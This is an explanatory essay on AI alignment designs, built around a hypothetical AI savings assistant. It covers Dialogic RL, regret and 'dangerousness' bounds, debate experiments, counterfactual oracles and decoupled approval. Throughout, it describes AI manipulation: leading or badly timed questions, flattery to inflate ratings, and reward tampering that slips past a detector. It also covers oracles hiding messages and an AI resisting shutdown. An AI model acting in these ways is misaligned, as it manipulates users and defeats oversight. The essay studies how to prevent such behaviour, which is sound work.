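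For Dialogic RL, these results show a problem with rewarding a refutation whenever the user rejects an annotation, because the AI would also have a reason to object to accurate explanations. The woman might then reject a good explanation of plan B because the refutation exaggerated the importance of a missing comma. An alternative is to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the known answers. Bob could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but he learned only slowly to convince the judge. This reward would also require someone to know which annotations were accurate.

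In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment studied these effects using best-of-n sampling as a cheaper way to simulate training, favouring the solutions and criticisms that did well with the judge. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main debater and 28 problems in programming, visual logic and formal mathematics. On the programming and formal mathematics problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone eventually favoured ones that were more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary criticism counteracted this. Selecting the most effective criticisms brought no measurable further gain, although the experiment was too small to rule one out.

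If that result holds up, a fixed critic might protect a judge almost as well as one trained to win, without learning the tricks that Bob learned. But in the DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, critics that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than having no critic. The two setups differ in many ways, and full training can discover tactics that a fixed set of samples would never contain. In a separate attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate, the method designed to prevent obfuscated arguments, the theory's assumptions about how debaters behave failed during training.

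### The gap between these tests and the intended use

In many of the experiments where debate did well, the debaters knew something the judge didn't, such as the text of a story. When the savings assistant asks the woman about risk, she has the missing information. The debaters can look up fund fees, but only she knows how badly she sleeps when share prices fall. An opponent can correct what the assistant told her about the market, but it can't quote a passage to show that she misreported her own feelings.

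Researchers also chose questions with known answers, in mathematics, code and factual claims, so that they could count errors. Kenton and colleagues warn that a model judge may be much worse at separating sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk on subjective questions, where no fact settles the matter. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, describe a related problem, that human feedback trains an AI on what its supervisor wants immediately and superficially, not on what she would want after reflection. Their benchmark scores debate, consultancy and other methods by how far each favours telling the truth over deceiving. This again requires knowing the right answers, which nobody has for the woman's tolerance of risk.

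None of these studies has trained modern debaters intensively against human judges. The people in Carro's experiments read arguments from a model that had not learned what would sway them, while the debaters that were trained intensively were judged by other models. A person would probably notice if Alice impersonated the judge, but training against people would favor tactics they don't notice, which could be much subtler, such as a reassuring tone. The results may therefore overstate how well human judges would do with a fully trained system.

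*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* suggests a way to account for human error when a person checks an AI's claims. It proposes limits on two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these were at most 20% and 10%, a false claim would survive one round at most 30% of the time and three independent rounds at most 2.7% of the time. But the rounds would not be independent if the first one changed how the person thought about the later ones. For example, someone the assistant misleads in the first round may carry out every later check with the same mistaken belief.

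In all of these experiments, the question comes from the experimenters or a dataset, and the AI systems compete or argue over the answer. Some consultancy experiments also let the judge question the AI, but none tests questions that an AI asks a user, as the savings assistant does. Researchers therefore have no direct evidence that an opponent can stop a leading question from distorting the user's reply.

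Researchers could adapt the memory experiment to test whether a second AI's objection prevents a false memory. After the chatbot asked about the security camera where the robbers dropped off the car, the second AI could point out that the robbers had arrived on foot. A memory test a week later would show whether the objection had worked, and whether it worked better when made before the person answered than after. Testing the question about missed growth would be harder, because there is no record of how much risk the woman was willing to take before anyone asked her.

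## Safety guarantees when the user can change their mind

There may be no such record because the woman never had a settled view. This is a problem for the mathematics of Dialogic RL as well as for experiments. The subjective regret bound compares the AI with the policy that is best by the user's beliefs, so if those beliefs keep shifting, the comparison has no fixed standard.

A change of mind causes no trouble when the user reasons by Bayes' rule, because all her later beliefs follow from her prior and the evidence. She can't expect evidence to move her in a particular direction. If she is 30% confident in shares today, her confidence tomorrow must also average 30% over everything she might learn overnight. But if she is 30% confident on dull days and 60% confident on sunny ones, a sunny forecast on a dull day lets her predict that her confidence will rise. The weather isn't evidence about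 shares, so no sensible prior produces both beliefs. Kosoy calls such users "fickle", meaning that they change their minds in ways an AI can't necessarily model as rational updating.

Suppose the woman scores bonds at 60 and shares at 45 on Monday, but by Friday she scores bonds at 50 and shares at 65. If the assistant buys bonds, its regret is 0 by Monday's beliefs and 15 by Friday's. If it buys shares, the figures are reversed. Kosoy's original rule was to believe the later answer, which would favour Friday's view regardless of what had happened to her in between.

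### Treating each moment as a separate player

When someone resolves at noon to skip dessert but orders it at eight, game theory can treat the person at noon and the person at eight as two players with different preferences. Kosoy extends this idea to beliefs.

A history h is the complete record of what the AI has done and observed so far. Each history has its own player, who chooses only the AI's next action. Together, the players' choices make up the AI's policy. Each player judges that policy by the reward function and beliefs the user has after that player's history. The user's beliefs are a probability distribution over R, the set of possible realities. In equilibrium, no player could do better by changing its own action while the others kept theirs.

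Let V_h be what the equilibrium is worth to the player at h, and let Q_h(a) be what that player expects if the AI takes action a now and follows the equilibrium afterwards. Leaving out discounting, the AI's regret is

Σ_t [V_{h_t} − Q_{h_t}(a_t)]

This regret is a sum of Bellman errors, each of which is the loss from one action as judged at the moment of acting. The sum includes only histories that occurred, and it is zero if the AI follows the equilibrium. If the user updates by Bayes' rule on what the AI observes, this regret equals ordinary subjective regret.

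Suppose the assistant can either lock the woman's savings into a five-year bond on Monday or wait until Friday and let her choose. She scores the bond at 58 because she would lose access to the money. She believes that by Friday her brother will have talked her into shares, whatever the facts are, so on Monday she scores waiting at 45. In equilibrium, the assistant locks the money away. If it waits, it has a regret of 58 − 45 = 13, even if it does what she wants on Friday.

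Now suppose she expects to see a good adviser instead of her brother. She thinks there is a 75% chance that she is cautious at heart, in which case bonds would be worth 64 and shares 36. Otherwise she is bold, and they would be worth 48 and 72. These figures average to her Monday scores of 60 and 45. If the adviser will help her find out which she is, waiting is worth

0.75 × 64 + 0.25 × 72 = 66

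This is more than 58, so the assistant should wait. She might buy shares in either case, but she expects her beliefs to become more accurate between Monday and Friday only with the adviser. Kosoy's revised design therefore needs no separate commitment mechanism.

Kosoy sees another advantage over designs that forecast what a user would write after thinking for a long time. Such a forecast might sample a future in which a hostile AI has taken over and is writing the user's answers, so it could reproduce the AI's message instead of the user's. If the savings assistant acted on a prediction of a letter the woman would send in ten years, a fraudster might have written it. Under Kosoy's scheme, a woman who knows about this danger gives such letters little weight, and so does the assistant.

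The drawback of this arrangement is that whoever moves first can limit the choices of everyone who moves later. If the woman panicked about a newspaper headline on Monday, the five-year bond stops her from reversing that day's decision on Friday, when she is calmer. The equilibrium would be different only if she suspected on Monday that she was panicking.

### Learning what one values and having it altered

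The set R contains a separate reward function for each player, and the user may be unsure of her own. Kosoy uses this to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes in a person's apparent values. A legitimate change improves the user's beliefs about her reward function, while an illegitimate one changes the function itself. The equilibrium policy encourages legitimate changes and avoids illegitimate ones.

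The adviser's visit is legitimate because the woman finds out whether she was cautious or bold all along. Suppose instead that six months of excitable market newsletters would make her enjoy the gamble and score shares at 80. Monday's player would still value them at 45, because it applies Monday's reward function. Sending the newsletters would lead her to buy shares worth 45 instead of bonds worth 60 by that standard, so the assistant has a reason not to send them. An assistant that maximized only her final score would send them.

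When the woman gets used to something, it is much harder to tell whether she has learned what she values or her values have changed. Suppose the assistant puts £2,000 of her savings into shares. She hates the first fall in price, minds the next one less, and after a year sleeps well through a bad month. She may have discovered that losses never mattered to her as much as she feared, or the year may have made them matter less to her. In the first case, the investment was a useful experiment that the assistant should encourage. In the second, the assistant has changed her values and should have left the money alone.

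Both accounts predict the same behaviour and the same replies each month, so watching her can't distinguish them. The assistant's conclusion therefore depends on its prior. Asking her afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because her answer would reflect values that may have changed.

Kosoy's framework does allow a better approach, consulting the woman beforehand. Her beliefs in January include beliefs about what a year of small losses would do to her, and January's player applies those beliefs. She might say that she would count getting used to losses as finding something out. But asking her is another query, and its wording could affect her answer, since the same year could be described by "Would you like to find out how brave you are?" or "Shall I train you out of your worrying?"

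The user may also want to change. Someone who is tired of lying awake might be glad to become less anxious, but a rule against altering her reward function seems to forbid it. The framework can allow this change if her current reward function already values becoming calmer, but it can't allow changes she would welcome only afterward, which probably include some of the best ones in most people's lives.

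### An AI too weak to understand the user

The new regret bound assumes that the AI's prior includes an accurate model of the user's beliefs, a kind of assumption learning theorists call realizability. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a plain-language account of her work, explains that Bayesian updating converges on the truth if the true hypothesis is among those under consideration, and that most guarantees are lost otherwise. It adds that complex real environments never meet this condition, because the world is too large to model exactly and contains the computer doing the modelling.

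People make this worse by modeling the AI in return. The woman's reply about risk depends partly on what she thinks the assistant will do with it, and what the assistant says next depends on what it thinks she meant. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the general difficulty that if Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, the simulation never ends.

An assistant with an inadequate model can fail even if it updates correctly at every step. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses: the woman is always cautious and answers "bonds" 90% of the time, or she is always bold and answers "shares" 90% of the time. In fact, she is bold in summer and cautious in winter, when the heating bills arrive. Five "shares" answers in July take the odds that she is bold from even to 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. The assistant then buys something she can't sell before winter. The regret bound gives no guarantee here,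 because neither hypothesis was true.

Kosoy describes the weakness as a failure to scale down. A very capable AI could model the user well enough for the bound to apply, and a very weak one couldn't do much harm. An AI between these extremes may be capable enough to cause a catastrophe but not to recognize that it should avoid one.

Whether that zone exists depends on whether an AI can imitate a person's thinking before it can gain a strategic advantage, roughly the power to prevail over everyone who might oppose it. Kosoy set out three possible worlds that differ on this point, distinguishing limited, short-term emulation of a person from long-term emulation that runs faster than real time. She was discussing rival designs that learn to plan by emulating people, such as a system that predicts what a person would conclude after long thought.

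| | When an AI can gain a strategic advantage | Dialogic RL | Systems that plan by emulating people |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | Before it can emulate a person even briefly | A problem, perhaps not a fatal one | Not workable in time |
| World B | After brief emulation, before long-term emulation | Favourable | Not workable in time |
| World C | Only after long-term emulation | Workable, at a disadvantage to unaligned AI | Workable, at a greater disadvantage |

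Dialogic RL needs only brief emulation because it predicts how a user would answer a question, not what the user would write after a year of work. Even in world C, Kosoy expects unaligned systems to win if someone deploys them before a defence is ready, since they use computing power more efficiently and take more risks. She thinks Dialogic RL would at least build the defence sooner.

Nobody has shown which of these scenarios is correct. Language models already simulate users in experiments such as the one by Williams and colleagues, which is some evidence that the ability to emulate a user briefly develops early. But a model that gives plausible replies may still be wrong about the particular user whose money it is investing.

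### Measuring the harm an AI could do

Kosoy therefore adds a separate requirement that applies even when the AI has no accurate model of the user. She calls the quantity it limits dangerousness. Choose some event S that the AI could observe, such as the arrival of a better AI. Then compare following the baseline policy until S with running the AI until S, assuming the best possible behaviour, by the user's beliefs, from S onwards in both cases:

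dangerousness = E[U | baseline until S, then optimal] − E[U | AI until S, then optimal]

If the result is zero or negative, running the AI was no worse than leaving it off. Kosoy wants a reasonable limit on this number for every S, in every reality that meets a few assumptions: the baseline is fairly safe, most questions are fairly safe, and the user's beliefs don't change too quickly.

Suppose the baseline leaves the woman's £100,000 in a savings account. The assistant instead puts £80,000 into a ten-year bond that she can't cash in. A year later, a much better assistant becomes available. These are her scores for the whole ten years:

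| | Same policy for ten years | Optimal policy after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 70 |
| Assistant | 55 | 58 |

If neither policy were ever replaced, the assistant would beat the baseline by 5 points. But the better assistant could have got 70 from untouched savings and can get only 58 from what is left, so the dangerousness is 12. The definition includes S because, without it, an AI could destroy opportunities that the baseline would never have used, and the comparison would show no loss.

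The definition also covers an attempt to switch the AI off. Suppose the baseline is to comply, and the user's stated beliefs favour a shutdown. The AI could comply, delay the shutdown without doing lasting damage, or do something irreversible to make the user stop trying. The irreversible response has high dangerousness because the loss is permanent. A long delay does too, because the user loses value for as long as it lasts. An AI with low dangerousness would therefore resist briefly at most. Alignment researchers call this willingness to accept correction "corrigibility".

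Developers also wouldn't have to understand how the AI finds its actions. The AI could attach a formal safety certificate to each action, and a simple program could check it. Only the checking program would need to be trustworthy, provided the rest of the system couldn't create harmful programs while searching for actions.

For a fickle user, Kosoy splits dangerousness into the loss from each action before S, and measures each loss by what the user believes and wants at that moment. She doesn't discuss a gap this leaves, which is that two actions can together do harm that neither loss captures. On Tuesday the assistant could show the woman an article that excites her for a day. By her Tuesday beliefs the loss is almost zero, because each loss is calculated as if the assistant returned to the baseline afterwards, and the excitement will pass. On Wednesday it buys the ten-year bond, and by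 what she believes while excited, the loss from that is zero too. Yet on Tuesday morning the woman would have put the combined loss at 12. Classing her excitement as corruption would close the gap, but only if the assistant could recognise it.

Kosoy suggests doing nothing or imitating a person as the baseline, but an AI would have to learn the imitation from examples. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* examines a related safeguard, which penalises an agent for departing from a trusted policy. Current language models use a version of it. The paper shows that this penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the agent has only a Bayesian model's predictions of the trusted policy. An assistant that stays close to its learned model of a careful adviser may therefore still behave very differently from any real adviser.

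### Learning about the user without a prior

An AI that always follows the baseline has zero dangerousness but is useless. To do better, it needs information about the user that remains valid even if its model of her is wrong. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains that a good prior isn't enough, because a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, while people live in only one. Statisticians call a guarantee frequentist if it holds for any source of data that meets the stated assumptions.

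Kosoy thinks such a guarantee is possible for a user's beliefs. She treats the beliefs as a function that assigns an answer to every question. The AI draws questions at random from a fixed distribution, predicts the user's answers and then checks its predictions. If they are right, the AI has learned something about the user, no matter how it made them.

Suppose the assistant chooses a method for predicting the woman's answers, then tests it on 300 randomly drawn questions. If every prediction is right, the assistant can be 95% confident that the method's error rate over the whole distribution is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If it instead tested 1,000 methods and kept whichever one passed, it would need about 1,000 questions for the same confidence. The calculation requires no assumptions about her psychology. If no method predicts her answers well, the assistant stays with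 the baseline.

The distribution has to be fixed because an assistant that chose its own test questions could choose the ones it found easy. But the test then bounds only the overall error rate, and the rate on a rare subject can be much higher. An overall error rate of 1% allows errors on up to 5% of the questions about a subject that makes up a fifth of the distribution. If annuities make up 0.5% of it, the assistant could be wrong on every question about them. This matters because the largest decisions are likely to be about some of the rarest subjects. The bound for each subject is the overall error rate divided by that subject's share of the distribution, and a similar division weakens a quantilizer's bound on risk, which is ε/φ.

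Kosoy herself doubts one of the assumptions, that people have a stable function from questions to answers even over a short time, because asking two ordinary questions in a different order can produce different replies. She argues that if a person's beliefs are so loose that several interpretations fit equally well, learning any one of them is good enough. That seems fair if chance picks the interpretation, but it is harder to accept if the assistant earns more from one order of questions than from another, as it did from the question about missed growth.

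### Why rebuttals conflict with a worst-case guarantee

The refutations that Dialogic RL borrows from debate sit badly with the limit on dangerousness. Kosoy's argument for this is brief, but it has four steps:

1. The limit has to hold in every reality that fits the assumptions, so the AI may leave the baseline only when it has solid grounds to rely on the user's answers.
2. By testing its predictions, the AI can become certain that the user would answer a given question in a given way.
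3. If debate is a necessary part of the design, that answer isn't enough. It counts only if the user would keep to it after hearing the rebuttals.
4. However many rebuttals have failed to move her, the AI can't rule out that one she hasn't heard would.

The AI therefore never has solid grounds to leave the baseline. It can still meet the limit by doing nothing, so the argument rules out only an AI that is both safe by this measure and useful.

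In the woman's debate about bonds and shares, for example, her reactions to the earlier objections would not have shown that the promise to her grandson could change her mind.

Kosoy does not take the matter further, and the replies below are not hers. One reply is to allow only a limited set of rebuttals. This works completely in the repeated version of the picture experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*. The judge sees four of 36 squares, and there are only 58,905 ways to choose them, so the researchers could compute the best possible play against the judge exactly, leaving no rebuttal unheard.

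That judge was a program, which can start afresh for every combination, whereas a person remembers the earlier ones. If the assistant tried 50 standard objections on the woman, she would have heard 49 of them before the last. It could test them on a model of her instead, but then the guarantee depends on the model. The set of objections would also have to be tiny compared with the number of possible texts.

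Restricting the set removes the logical conflict, but the guarantee then covers only the listed objections, so the woman's safety depends on whoever wrote the list. The assistant could truthfully certify that none of the 50 objections would change her mind and still buy the wrong plan because the promise to her grandson wasn't among them.

The other reply is to settle for an average-case guarantee. Suppose the assistant draws rebuttals at random, as it drew questions, and correctly predicts that none of 300 would change the user's answer. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such rebuttals would change it. Since dangerousness is an expected loss, a small chance of a moderate loss might be acceptable.

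But debate is useful because the opponent searches for the best objection. If one rebuttal in 10,000 mentions the grandson, a random sample of 300 will miss it 97% of the time, while an opponent that searches through 50,000 will almost certainly find it. An average-case guarantee therefore gives the least assurance about the objections that debate is meant to find.

Quantilizing the opponent's search is a compromise between a strong opponent and a safety guarantee, because a more selective opponent requires more successful predictions for the same guarantee. The opponent picks at random from the top share φ of rebuttals. If at most a share δ of all rebuttals would change the user's answer, the opponent will change it with probability at most δ/φ. With δ at 1% and φ at 10%, this is 10%. If the opponent were ten times as selective, lowering the probability to 1% would require δ below 0.01%,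 which takes about 30,000 successful predictions instead of 300. Kosoy has since proposed quantilizing debate for a different reason, to keep a superintelligent debater from producing text that stops the judge from reasoning at all.

A designer could also drop debate, since her argument applies only if debate is necessary. The problem of one-sided explanations would then return.

### From asking the user to studying her past

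Kosoy's next step was to strengthen the comparison with the user. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* dates her Hippocratic principle to March 2021. In its formal version, V_user(T) is the value, from the user's point of view, of the situation at time T if she carries on alone, and V_AI(T) is its value if the AI acts. For every T, the AI has to satisfy

E[(V_user(T) − V_AI(T))⁺] ≤ ε

The expectation runs over the universes the AI considers possible, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the assistant would gain the woman 10 points in one and lose her 4 in the other. On average she would gain 3 points, but gains in a universe where the assistant understands her can't offset harm in one where it doesn't, so the formula counts only the loss, 0.5 × 4 = 2. If ε is 0.5, the assistant isn't allowed to go ahead.

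Her 2023 overview changes the approach more radically. In Physicalist Superimitation, the AI treats the user as a program running somewhere in the universe, works out what goals that program pursues, and pursues them more effectively. It doesn't rely on a dialogue to learn those goals. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI identifies all the agents, picks out the user, and infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the best expected result. One way to pick out the user is to start the AI in a room with the user, because the two then affect each other more quickly and directly than any other agent affects either of them.

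To prevent manipulation, the AI imitates only the user as she was before it began to influence her. The savings assistant would pursue the goals she had when she first switched it on, and nothing it asked her later could change which goals it pursued. As with Armstrong and colleagues' remedy, the assistant can still be wrong about her, but it gains nothing by changing her.

The overview keeps the standard behind the subjective regret bound, which is to judge the AI by the user's own beliefs and values. Kosoy is pessimistic about corrigibility in general because she considers it an unnatural concept and therefore hard to formalise, but the overview names the Hippocratic principle as a weak version that may be feasible.

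Kosoy has mostly dropped the assumption that the user's preferences change. She now starts with a user who has one utility function, and would add changing preferences only if this simpler model proved inadequate. She suspects it may be adequate. People who learn that they have behaved irrationally tend to change what they do, which suggests to her that the irrationality comes from limited computation or noise and isn't part of what they want. She also thinks that a person's successive selves might cooperate well enough to act as one agent.

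This works for the woman who is bolder on sunny days, since she would probably be embarrassed to learn of it, but it works less well if her values really change. The AI infers a whole program, so it can account for how she would have responded to new facts. But if she becomes a different sort of person at 75, after a bereavement or a late marriage, the assistant goes on serving the values she had when she switched it on at 70. This drawback comes from the same rule that removes its reason to change her.

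The scheme is still informal. The rules of its underlying mathematical framework prevented an agent from objecting to a computation being run, so the AI might have ignored a user who wanted some computation never to run. A later comment on the overview reports a proposed solution. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's funding request to hire a third researcher for her group, still lists Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate protocol. Her author page lists two papers from 2025, one on ambiguous online learning and the other on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory. Both belong to the general theory of learning agents that any such protocol would need.

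## Which questions are safe to ask

Under Kosoy's later scheme, the assistant would pursue the goals the woman had before it could influence her. But an assistant that manages her money today still has to ask her what she wants, so its designers need a way to tell which questions leave her answers reliable. Research on debate, Dialogic RL and related designs suggests six tests, which are easiest to compare on particular questions:

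- **Plain:** "How much of your savings might you need to take out in the next two years?"
- **Leading:** "How much growth are you prepared to miss by leaving your money in the bank?"
- **Timed:** "Share prices fell 7% today. Would you like an income that can't fall?"

The assistant asks the timed question on the evening of the fall. Its statement about prices is accurate, and an annuity would provide such an income, but the assistant has waited for a bad day because people are more likely to say yes when they are frightened.

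### Short exchanges in a fixed format

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) study oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that at least one of an oracle's possible outputs would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest reward. An oracle that could write anything would therefore write that output. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of outputs that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no".

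The savings assistant could similarly work from an approved list of questions with fixed wordings and multiple-choice replies, so it couldn't tailor a question to this woman's weaknesses. Reviewers could leave the question about missed growth off the list, if they noticed it was leading. But they might well approve "Would you like an income that can't fall?", which is a sensible question on most days. The assistant could still wait to ask it until the evening of a market crash, when the television news would have frightened her.

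A safe list also doesn't guarantee safe combinations. Suppose designers trust any message of up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the oracles could then each supply half of a dangerous message if the designers can't check one half before they see the other. The reward must also be episodic, meaning each oracle maximizes only the reward for its next output. The savings assistant can't easily meet this condition, because the result of an investment depends on everything it has asked.

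The paper also identifies which questions people can safely put to a low-bandwidth oracle. An oracle that names a share as a likely winner may push up its price and so make its own answer correct. A question is "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything:

argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)]

Here o′ ranges over the permitted answers, R is the reward and ∅ is a blank answer.

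The same idea applies to questions an AI asks a user. Asking about the woman's rent doesn't change it, but she may not have decided how much risk she will tolerate until someone asks, and then the question helps to create the answer. An assistant can therefore ask about dates, sums and promises more freely than about attitudes. The plain question is mostly of the safer kind, because she already knows about the roof and the grandson.

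### Hiding the output during training

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give longer answers. It states a number, o, as its prediction of some quantity, F. Occasionally, at random, an erasure event occurs: nobody ever sees the prediction, and an automatic system waits for the real value of F and scores the oracle. The rest of the time, the designers shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 before anyone reads its prediction. The reward is

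R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Because only erased predictions count, the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its prediction. A manipulative message gains it nothing, since it earns nothing whenever a person reads the message.

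The researchers tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 without a published prediction made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published predictions could predict 10.5 and make that come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error on erased predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting the profits companies would make if nobody read the predictions.

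Designers could adapt this to the savings assistant. Each month, the assistant would predict how the woman would answer one standard question about risk. In a few randomly chosen months, the designers would withhold all the assistant's messages from her, have a human adviser ask the question, and score the prediction. The assistant couldn't raise that month's score with a leading question. But what it told her the month before might still influence her, so the protection fails if the assistant plans more than a month ahead.

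Users can also undo the protection by repeating their questions. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that people who don't see an answer will probably ask again, perhaps in other words. Once they read the new answer, the hidden one has in effect reached them, and training again rewards predictions that influence events. Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves warn against asking a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden.

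The same thing can happen when two companies each run an oracle and people respond to whichever prediction they can see. If both oracles predict a profit of 10.5 for the company above, each is right even when its own prediction stays hidden, because people have read the other one.

*Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes how two counterfactual oracles could cooperate without communicating if each expected the other to cooperate. Each would hide a design for a hostile AI in the least significant digits of its answer, and that AI would then reward the other oracle. This failure depends on how the oracles reason about each other's choices, so it is much more speculative than the problem of repeated questions.

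Commenters on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* disagree about how dangerous the training would be. One worries that an oracle with such rare rewards will try many answers at random and might stumble on one that persuades people to release it. Another thinks the chance is infinitesimal and sees nothing in training that would favour such a message. Some also doubt that designers could build a scoring system that a very capable AI couldn't hack. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures occur only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real answers.

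Both oracle designs are also less useful than an ordinary assistant. *Contest*, which announces a $1,000 prize for good questions to ask these oracles, acknowledges that people can't ask them whatever they like or have long discussions to clarify terms. Dialogic RL depends on such discussions to build its shared language.

### Asking about a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. It may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. Their method, decoupled approval, asks for feedback on one action while the system takes another. At each step, the system:

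1. observes the current state, s;
2. draws an action a from its policy π and, independently, an action k from the same policy;
3. takes action a, which leads to a new state s′;
4. asks how much the user approves of k, and receives the true approval δ(s, k) plus any distortion c(s′) that a has caused;
5. updates its policy according to the approval it received for k.

The approval is supposed to take long-term consequences into account, so the system maximises it one step at a time. With θ as the policy's parameters and α as the size of each adjustment, the update is

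θ ← θ + α · [δ(s, k) + c(s′)] · ∇ log π(k | s)

The distortion averages to zero. Because a and k are independent, its expected contribution is E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)], and the second factor is always zero.

Suppose the assistant can send the woman either a plain report, which she would normally rate 6, or flattery, which she would normally rate 4. Flattery puts her in a good mood, which raises every rating she gives by 5 points. If she rates each message after reading it, flattery scores 9 and the report 6, so the assistant learns to flatter her. With decoupled approval, and both messages equally likely, the good mood affects half her ratings of each. The report then averages 8.5 and flattery 6.5, so the assistant learns to send the report.

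The proof assumes that tampering shifts the feedback on every query by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which specifically raise the approval they themselves receive. Suppose flattery raises only her rating of flattery. If the assistant flatters her with probability p, that rating averages 4 + 5p, which exceeds 6 when p is above 0.4. An assistant that starts above that rate would learn to flatter her always, while one that starts below it would learn to stop. The researchers suspect that the method can still work when such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

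Talking about missed growth also breaks the assumption, because it makes "buy shares" sound better and "buy bonds" sound worse. The method controls only which action the assistant asks about, so the assistant could use leading words to ask her about that action. The method also allows the timed question, because the assistant draws k from a policy that responds to the current state, which includes the fall in share prices.

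The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's feedback, and the agent could corrupt this record by moving the blocks. The table shows results for the versions based on policy gradients, the kind of update shown above, and for three comparison agents.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
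|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from maximising approval one step at a time, which reduced tampering from 78% to 18%. An agent trained this way tampers when it comes across the blocks but has no incentive to seek them out. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that gains nothing from it. In another version, based on Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would give approval.

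Penalising an assistant for questions that a classifier recognises as leading might teach it to ask leading questions that the classifier misses. The tampering detector failed in this way. It caught every episode with tampering when the researchers tried it on a separate agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

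Decoupled approval is demanding for the user, who has to judge actions that the assistant may never take and foresee their long-term effects. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, so a practical version would need to learn from far fewer judgements.

### Drawing the question and the day at random

An assistant can't choose a question for its effect if it draws every question at random from a fixed distribution. Kosoy uses such draws to test an AI's predictions about the user. To prevent manipulation, the assistant would also have to draw the wording and the day at random. Suppose share prices fall sharply on 5 of the year's 250 trading days. An assistant that chooses the day can always ask about a guaranteed income on one of those 5, while a random draw would pick one of them only 2% of the time.

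The leading question passes this test if it is in the distribution. Drawing questions at random stops training from making leading questions more common, but they stay as common as they were among the questions the designers collected. The test also makes the assistant much less useful. If one question in fifty is useful, as in the earlier example, the assistant would ask fifty questions on average to get one useful reply. It also couldn't follow up on what the woman said. If she mentioned the roof, it couldn't ask when the work was due until it happened to draw that question.

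Random checking would take less work. A commenter on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* cites Paul Christiano's "counterfactual oversight", in which people check a random subset of a system's decisions, chosen after the system has made them. If the system can't predict which decisions people will check, it can't behave better on those alone. A developer could let the savings assistant choose its own questions but hold back one in a hundred for people to review. The reviewers would need to see the date and the day's news as well as the wording, or the timed question would look harmless.

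### Asking again in other words

A designer could have the assistant ask the same question in two opposing ways and rely only on replies that agree. In the earlier example, 30% of users chose plan B after a neutral question and 60% after the leading one. If the leading question never pushes anyone towards plan A, then out of every 100 users, 30 choose B both times, 40 choose A both times, and the other 30, exactly those moved by the wording, change their answer.

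This test works only if users answer the second question afresh. If the assistant asked the leading question first, and all 30 users repeated their answer to appear consistent, every user would pass even if the leading question had swayed them. The memory experiment suggests that waiting a week might not help. Asking the neutral question first is safer, though a user's answer to it could carry over and hide the effect of the leading one.

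Getting the same answer to both wordings also proves little if the wordings share a fault. The assistant could ask about missed growth and then about possible losses without mentioning the roof either time. On the evening of a crash, the woman might want a guaranteed income however the assistant described it. The assistant would have to ask again on a calmer day to tell whether fear had changed her answer.

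The main drawback is that the assistant no longer has a usable answer from 30 users in 100. For them, it could stay with the baseline, such as leaving the money where it is, which may be right if they have no settled preference.

### Inviting an objection

An opponent could point out to the woman that the leading question mentions growth she might miss but not money she might lose. If she still says "shares", she has at least considered both. This test can catch facts that two versions of a question both leave out, because the opponent can bring up the roof when neither version does. As in debate, the opponent needs access to the relevant facts and a reason to raise them.

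But an answer can survive an objection for bad reasons. After the timed question, the opponent could tell the woman that prices have recovered from earlier falls and that the annuity is irreversible. She might accept both points and still be too frightened to change her mind, and the more frightened she is, the more likely her answer is to pass the test.

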